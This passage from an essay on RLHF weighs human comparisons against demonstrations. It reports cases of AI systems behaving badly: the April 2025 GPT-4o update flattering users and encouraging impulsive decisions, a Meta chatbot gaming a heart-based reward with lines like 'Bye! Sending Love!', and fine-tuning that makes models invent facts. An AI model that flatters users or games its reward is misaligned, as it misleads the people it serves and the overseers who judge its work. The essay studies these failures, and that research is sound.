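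The correction doesn't show that voters were wrong to like those answers. LMSYS warns that longer answers may also be better, for instance when a model explains its reasoning step by step. In that case the correction takes away credit the model deserved. The correction also can't adjust for a cue that nobody has measured.

Arena later added emoji and tone to the regression. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that, with these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Meta had tuned the experimental Llama for this kind of contest. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised “to optimize for human preference”.

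Neutral answers lose to very enthusiastic ones 64% of the time and to very negative ones 54% of the time. Arena thinks the very negative answers win because some users ask a chatbot to insult them as a joke. Those users want a harsh answer, so a regression that treats tone as only a matter of style will wrongly discount it.

The side of the screen an answer appears on is a much clearer surface cue, since it can't make the answer better. In May 2026, Arena reported in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that votes from a new format, which turns some ordinary chats into comparisons, were biased toward the answer on the left. It corrected for this by adding a term to the regression. Scale AI's rival leaderboard also controls for how long each answer takes to load (*SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, 2025).

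### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what went wrong.

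OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, “which had been holding sycophancy in check”. It says that thumbs ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that they can favour agreeable answers.

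Before release, the new model did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour “felt” slightly off, and several worried about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the experts' vague doubts, a decision it later called “the wrong call”.

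This supports the view that people can approve of answers that serve them badly. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may enjoy praise for a business plan at first and regret it a year later, but a thumbs-up records only the first reaction. The trial couldn't reveal the problem because it also measured approval. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that raters approved more of a model's outputs after RLHF, even though the outputs were correct no more often.

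This case is weaker evidence for trusting demonstrations over comparisons, because the experts who had doubts were also judging the model's answers. Unlike the users, they had spent a long time with the model and knew OpenAI's written guidelines for its behaviour. It supports slow, informed judgement over quick approval, which Christiano also recommended for alignment research.

Outsiders also can't tell how much of the harm came from the thumbs ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including the use of memory (information about the user from earlier chats). OpenAI says that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. In a later test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, adding a short profile of the user before the question raised GPT-4o's rate of inappropriate agreement from about 28% to 46%. Some sycophancy can therefore arise after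 training, whatever reward the developer used.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found positive feelings about ChatGPT's sycophancy, or related behaviour, in about 10% of the user discussions it examined. One person, writing as a mental health professional, defended the chatbot's affirming style. Warmth can help someone in distress, so a developer that removed everything users found flattering would probably remove some valuable behaviour.

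### Later cases at Meta

Meta has tested a similar reward more openly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to an answer with a heart ("Love"). They then trained three versions of a Llama model, varying only the weight of this reward relative to rewards for helpfulness and safety.

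In a live trial, the version with a moderate weight received 9.7% more hearts than the version with none, and the version with a high weight received 28% more. Users give hearts to only about one message in 1,000, so even the larger increase is roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. The tone became more positive and bubbly, while scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Under heavy optimisation, the model also learned to end its answers with lines such as “Bye! Sending Love!”, because users often give a heart when they finish a pleasant conversation.

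Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to win hearts, the heart predictor's average score had a 0.95 correlation with changes in the rate of hearts. The predictor was accurate when the chatbot wasn't trained to raise its score, but training the chatbot to raise the score taught it to do so without giving better answers. The helpfulness reward came from annotators' comparisons, so both of the conflicting rewards came from people's reactions to outputs.

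*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a clearer failure in Meta's chatbots for social conversation. The team developed 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. After the public launch in July 2024, it tested each new version on a random share of users and measured their usage. On prompts from real users, the reward model preferred the twelfth version's answers to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. Yet among people who used the chatbots at all, usage fell by 2.9%. On prompts from internal testers, the reward model preferred the older version.

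The team concluded that it had trained too hard against a reward model that was unreliable on the new answers. It now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning, and usage rose again with the next versions. Unlike OpenAI's trial, this one exposed the problem before anyone had to rely on experts' impressions, but only because users lost interest, so it would have missed the problem in a version that flattered people into staying longer.

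### Surface habits in demonstrations

Demonstrations have superficial patterns too. A demonstrator may follow a house style, hurry, or paste in text from a chatbot. For example, a model trained on the news highlights that Stiennon and colleagues studied would sometimes leave out a key point, as the journalists did.

The evidence about demonstrations is less direct than the evidence about comparisons. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. They infer that pretraining on general text and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. They couldn't tell how much each contributed, so the sycophancy may have come from internet text rather than from demonstrators.

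Developers also fine-tune models on examples that no person wrote. OpenAI says that its ideal responses come from “humans or existing models”. If an existing model learned its style from comparisons, its examples can pass raters' tastes on to a new model before any rater has seen the new model's work. The link is explicit in *CharacterFlywheel*, where a model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer becomes a fine-tuning example if its score is high enough. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers with emoji, the examples will therefore contain more emoji.

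Meta's team watches for this by comparing the answers that the reward model accepts with those it rejects. The team measures features such as length, emoji use and stock phrases like "I feel like...", and looks for any that are much more common among the accepted answers. It also checks the model's outputs after each stage of training to see where a habit came from. Developers could similarly compare human demonstrations with answers that the same people wrote with more time or without a style guide.

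Repeatedly training a model on the answers raters prefer can turn an occasional habit into a nearly constant one, even when the preference is weak. If 20% of demonstrations open with a compliment, a model that imitates them will open with one about 20% of the time. Suppose raters choose the answer with the compliment 56% of the time when only one of two has it, which is about the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any feature. If a developer repeatedly trains the model to match the answers raters choose, the compliment will appear in 90% of answers after about 30 rounds.

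Comparisons can also fail to remove a habit that nearly all the demonstrations share. If every answer raters see opens with a compliment, the developer can't tell from their choices whether they would prefer answers without one. To find out, the developer would have to include some answers that don't open with a compliment.

Inferring a reward from demonstrations also risks treating the demonstrator's habits as goals. Wiliński and colleagues' classifier rewarded answers for resembling demonstrations by GPT-5.1, and length was one of the features it used. If GPT-5.1 writes longer answers than a question needs, the trained model could earn reward for doing the same. Learning jointly from demonstrations and comparisons wouldn't correct this if raters also favour long answers.

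## Which signal should decide when they diverge

Demonstrations and comparisons can both contain surface habits, so a developer can't just pick the unbiased one when they conflict. The developer can trust the comparisons, trust the demonstrations, let different people decide different aspects of an answer, or wait and ask for more information. Each policy has a good argument for it but fails in some cases.

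### Trusting comparisons

The best argument for siding with raters still comes from the Llama 2 team, who argue that a rater can approve a better answer than any demonstrator could write. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that this advantage is largest in creative work. A writer has to search a vast space of possible texts, whereas a judge only has to assess the one on the page. Creative work must also be new, and having to avoid familiar solutions makes the writer's search harder.

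Judging novelty takes knowledge too, since someone who has read few detective stories may mistake a stock plot for an original one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* also concedes that when nobody can check an answer exactly, choosing by judgement raises expected quality but doesn't guarantee a correct output. Even that benefit requires raters to pick the better output more often than not. Wen and colleagues' raters did worse than chance in one version of the reading task, so a developer who sided with them against an accurate demonstrator would usually have been wrong.

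### Trusting demonstrations

One reason to favor demonstrations is that a demonstrator has to think about every sentence, while a rater can choose in seconds. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) give more reasons in *Inverse-RLignment*, which argues for learning from demonstrations alone. They argue that raters' choices are noisy, partly because both answers usually come from the same model and may hardly differ. Comparisons are also expensive, since developers get the best results by collecting new ones throughout training. Developers also have to make assumptions about how raters choose, and may be unable to show private data to outside raters. Demonstrations often exist already, for example in the diagnoses and prescriptions that doctors record.

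In another version of the paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment* (2024), they explain what is wrong with the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model. It treats all questions as equally easy to judge, which they liken to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker. They suggest adding a term for difficulty. If both answers are equally hard to judge, their formula becomes

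P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / v),

where a larger v means a harder judgement. The usual formula sets v to 1. Suppose v is really 3 and the better answer's reward is 2 higher. Raters will pick it 66% of the time instead of 88%, and a learner that assumes v is 1 will infer a difference of only 0.67. But it will still rank the answers correctly. A consistent preference for polish is more serious because it can reverse the ranking, and no value of v corrects for that.

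Learning a reward from demonstrations also requires assumptions. Sun and van der Schaar train a reward model to tell good examples from bad ones. If the good examples are demonstrations and the bad ones are the language model's own answers, the reward model may only learn to recognise the demonstrator's habits, such as a favourite verb. They therefore fine-tune the language model on the demonstrations first, then use its answers from after fine-tuning as good examples and its earlier answers as bad ones. This should reduce the problem, but fine-tuning can also teach the language model to use the demonstrator's favourite verbs.

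They tested the method on prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, with GPT-4 as the demonstrator. A small model wrote several answers to each prompt, and two reward models, one trained on GPT-4's demonstrations and the other on human comparisons, each picked the best answer. On harmlessness, the demonstration-based model's picks won 42% of the time, lost 23%, and tied the rest. On helpfulness, they won 32% and lost 38%. Both reward models clearly improved on fine-tuning alone.

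The results show that developers can train a competitive reward model on demonstrations instead of only imitating them. But GPT-4 also judged the results and may have favoured outputs like its own. Since no person wrote the demonstrations, the experiment can't show that people take more care writing responses than comparing them.

Sun and van der Schaar claim that demonstrations are always of higher quality, though they accept that demonstrators can be biased. The Reddit summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' study are a counterexample, because a developer who trusted them over the trained raters would have chosen the more careless source.

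### When a perfect demonstration misleads

Demonstrations can do harm even when they are entirely correct. Goldberg (2023) makes this argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* and credits much of it to a talk by John Schulman, then at OpenAI. The argument concerns questions a model must answer from memory, rather than requests to summarise a text or write a story.

Suppose a demonstrator correctly names the founder of an obscure company. If the model has already learned the name, training on the answer teaches it to use what it has learned. If it hasn't, it may memorise that one fact, which does little harm. But it may also learn the more general habit of giving a plausible name whether or not it has learned the right one. Hiring better demonstrators won't prevent this, because the problem is a mismatch between what they know and what the model has learned, and the developer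 can't easily tell what the model has learned.

Goldberg extends the warning to developers who train one model on another's answers. The new model learns to make things up where it lacks knowledge the original has, and may learn to answer "I don't know" where it has knowledge the original lacks. Sun and van der Schaar run this risk by using GPT-4 to train much smaller models.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own answers, and invented answers should usually score badly. Goldberg suggests a high reward for a right answer, a lower one for abstaining and a heavy penalty for a wrong answer. With rewards of 1, 0 and −3, for example, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above 75%. But the scheme works only if the scorer notices wrong answers, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most factual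 errors in confident text.

A reader objected in the comments that OpenAI's own data contradicted this. In its study of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, models trained only on demonstrations made up fewer facts than models also trained with RLHF. Another reader replied that this was true only of the largest model.

#### Later tests

Experiments since then have confirmed that unfamiliar facts can do harm, but they only partly support Goldberg's explanation. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first tested which facts Google's PaLM 2-S could already recall, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. When all the training facts were unknown, the model's accuracy on other questions it had reliably answered before was 96% at the best stopping point but 56% after long training. The model learned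 unknown facts slowly, so stopping early avoided most of the damage. Removing those facts from the training data also worked.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports a similar loss. When a model was trained on facts about new people, its knowledge of the people it had already learned about fell quickly, faster than it learned the new facts.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the damage and tested three explanations, including Goldberg's. They taught a model which countries various invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. If the model were learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds should do similar harm. But after a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 percentage points with realistic names and by no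 more than 4 with codes. They conclude that new facts mainly interfere with memories of similar ones, so learning where Bergadena is can make the model forget where Milan is.

That result doesn't refute Goldberg, because Kaplan and colleagues measured only the loss of answers the model once knew, while Goldberg was mostly concerned with questions it could never answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work that fits Goldberg's account better. In that work, fine-tuned models answered unknown questions by imitating the unknown examples from their training.

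Comparisons can cause the same problem. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had a model write biographies with and without a search tool, then trained a Llama 2 model on these biographies in several ways. The table shows factual accuracy scores out of 100.

| Biographies by | Score |
|---|---|
| The original model | 39.1 |
| The original model with search | 55.4 |
| A model fine-tuned on the unaided biographies | 37.9 |
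| A model fine-tuned on the search-aided biographies | 35.7 |
| A model then trained to prefer search-aided biographies to unaided ones | 23.5 |
| A model trained to prefer the more accurate of its own unaided biographies | 41.6 |

Training on more accurate examples made the model less accurate, and using those examples as the winners in comparisons was far worse. Accuracy improved only when the model had generated both biographies in a pair. So the harm seems to come from training on facts the model hasn't already learned, whether they appear in demonstrations or comparisons. Ordinary RLHF carries less of this risk because raters usually compare the model's own answers.

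Developers can also edit demonstrations to fit what the model knows. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, took 3,468 crowdsourced answers and questioned a small Qwen 3 model about each factual claim in them. They deleted the claims it couldn't consistently recall, about a fifth of the total, and trained it on the rest. When the trained model wrote biographies, evidence supported 56% of its claims, compared with 36% after training on the unedited answers. But it refused to write about 252 of 500 people, up from 4, and the number of supported claims fell by about half.

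Reinforcement learning also does not automatically teach a model to admit ignorance. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard training could cut a model's rate of refusing unanswerable questions by more than 80%. Making a tenth of the training problems unanswerable reversed much of that drop. Training a model directly to refuse also has limits. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), a model trained to refuse questions that tend to elicit one type of invented answer refused 82% of new questions of that type, but only 28% of questions that tend to elicit another type.

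The demonstrator is still as good a guide to what people want. Naming the correct founder is still the best answer, and a reward learned from demonstrations could reflect that. Goldberg argues against training the model to imitate the answer, so a developer could learn the reward from demonstrations and still train the model on its own outputs.

### Deciding by dimension

A single answer contains facts, a tone and often some values, and there is no obvious reason why the same people should decide all three. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers should first work out why an annotator's judgement counts. In Coyne's account, an annotator may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, give evidence about some fact, or hold authority as a representative of the public.

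Coyne discusses people who judge outputs. The last column of the table extends the idea to conflicts between raters and demonstrators.

| Role | Why the judgement counts | What to do in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | It predicts what the designers would say | The designers may overrule either side |
| Evidence | It helps establish a fact, or what a community believes or wants | Follow the more reliable signal |
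| Authority | The people who make it represent the public | Follow the representatives, within reason |

OpenAI gave its InstructGPT labelers the first role. According to Coyne, the team said openly that it was “aligning to our preferences”, and it was reluctant to hire applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. The same labelers wrote demonstrations and made comparisons, and the researchers graded applicants on both, so the role can reasonably be applied to demonstrators too. If the labelers' demonstrations had been short and their comparisons had favoured long answers, the researchers could have rejected either.

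When people are giving evidence, their input should be weighted by how likely they are to be right. A pharmacist's demonstration should outweigh a crowd's vote on the correct dose of a medicine, but a crowd with a reference book might outweigh a hurried pharmacist. Raters who overlook a wrong dose because the layout is polished have made a mistake.

How a developer should treat raters' liking for polish depends partly on whether the raters have the authority to decide how a chatbot should behave. If representatives of the public want it to sound warm and use headings, they don't have to prove that either makes its answers better, and their liking may be a preference to respect. Few raters have this authority, however. On Coyne's account, they would have to be a random or representative group, and the company would have to agree to let them decide. Even then, a rater who picks a confident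 answer because it seems more accurate hasn't expressed a preference for confidence.

Coyne recommends a separate process for each dimension. Evidence from people who know the subject should settle factual accuracy, and evidence about a community's standards should settle whether a phrase is offensive. The public's representatives should decide whether a chatbot takes sides in a political controversy. Designers should mostly decide tone, because no tone is objectively correct and the company has an interest in how its product sounds. A company could therefore choose a plain style even if raters liked a bubbly one, though their votes would still be evidence of what customers enjoy.

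A company can't credibly say its raters speak for the public if it has removed the ones who disagree with its staff. Coyne warns that such a claim can make a company seem less responsible for decisions it still controls.

The approach works badly when the dimensions affect one another. Suppose a pharmacist's demonstration lists every side effect of a drug, while patients prefer a shorter and more reassuring answer. Experts can establish the side effects and designers can choose the tone, but someone still has to decide how many rare side effects to leave out. Coyne acknowledges that the weighting of dimensions is unresolved, but replies that any single reward already contains such a weighting and that developers can ask which of the three roles applies to it. This reply leaves open which role should apply. Separate questions may not produce separate judgements either, since Hosking and colleagues'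 raters also marked irrelevant answers down for factual errors.

### Keeping both possibilities open

A developer who can't tell which source is wrong may not have to choose yet. Multitask Inverse Reward Design, for example, keeps a range of possible rewards, so a machine can act before resolving every doubt. Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who designed the method, point out that it would be absurd if a household robot had to learn how its owner wants the walls painted before it could bake a cake. The robot should do what the possible rewards agree on and ask about paint later.

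A chatbot could handle the head-injury question this way. Both the physician and the chatbot listed the danger signs, so the reply could begin with those and then offer a fuller explanation. A developer could likewise train on the examples where demonstrators and raters agree and set the others aside for review.

This caution won't reveal a mistake that both sources share, and it can delay urgent advice. If the person with the head injury is becoming confused, the chatbot should tell them to get help immediately, not ask how much detail they want. Asking the same raters the same question again will mostly reproduce their first answer, so a new question must be one for which the possible explanations predict different answers.

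### Checks for a particular disagreement

In the earlier example, raters preferred both B and C to A, the demonstrator's usual answer. Both are more polished than A, but B is a worse answer and C is a better one. Four checks could help a developer tell the two cases apart. The sequence combines methods from separate studies and is not an established protocol.

The table shows the expected results if raters are wrong about B and right about C. The percentages come from the Bradley–Terry formula, and the third row assumes that help halves the value raters put on polish.

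| Check | B beats A | C beats A |
|---|---|---|
| Original comparison | 73% | 88% |
| Give A as much polish as its rival | 27% | 73% |
| Give raters time, sources or critiques | 50% | 82% |
| Ask the demonstrator to choose | 27% | 73% |
| Test against ground truth | No | Yes |

**Developers can equalise the surface cue and repeat the comparison.** B loses once A is equally polished, while C keeps a smaller lead. Each cue requires a rewritten answer and a new round of comparisons. The rewriting can also change the content, as it may have done when Yang and colleagues lengthened legal answers. The check works only for cues that the developer has thought of. It shows that raters' preference for B depended on polish, but raters may have been right to reward that polish if B's headings help readers find what they need.

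**Developers can give raters more time, sources or critiques.** In the example, this help removes B's lead but leaves most of C's. Expert time is expensive, though, and raters with help can still miss most hidden flaws, as Saunders and colleagues' labelers did. *Diptych* (2026) describes an AI tool for comparing pieces of music. Its users began writing longer and more technical judgements, but expert support for those judgements did not rise to match. A developer should therefore judge the help by how often it makes raters' choices more accurate on cases with known answers, not by whether their explanations improve.

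When the signals diverge, it helps to ask the demonstrator whether the preferred output is better than their own, and why. Choosing B takes no writing effort, so a demonstrator who left it unwritten only because it was too much work would now pick it over A. In the example, the demonstrator rejects B and accepts C, which suggests that they disliked B but were unable to write C. Their reasons could show what they had overlooked. The check takes only a few minutes per answer if the demonstrator is still available.

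However, demonstrators may overrate their own work or underrate a machine's. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people rated poems 0.81 points higher when told that a human had written them than when told that an AI had. Hiding who wrote each text would help, but people can often recognise their own writing. Polish may also sway demonstrators when they are judging text rather than writing it.

**Developers can test against ground truth where it exists.** Specialists checking a medical answer would find that B is worse than A and C is better, whatever the demonstrator and raters thought. Developers should start with this check if they already have an answer key. Without one, it is likely to be the most expensive check.

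An answer key can also be wrong about C, because the demonstrator didn't think of it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that when language models list acceptable answers, they leave out valid ones without any sign that something is missing. A program that checks C against such a list may mark it wrong and so wrongly favor the demonstrator's answer. A person should therefore read any answer that raters strongly prefer but the key marks wrong. There may be no key for tone. If A and B contain the same facts and people still disagree about which sounds better, the developer has to decide whose taste should count.
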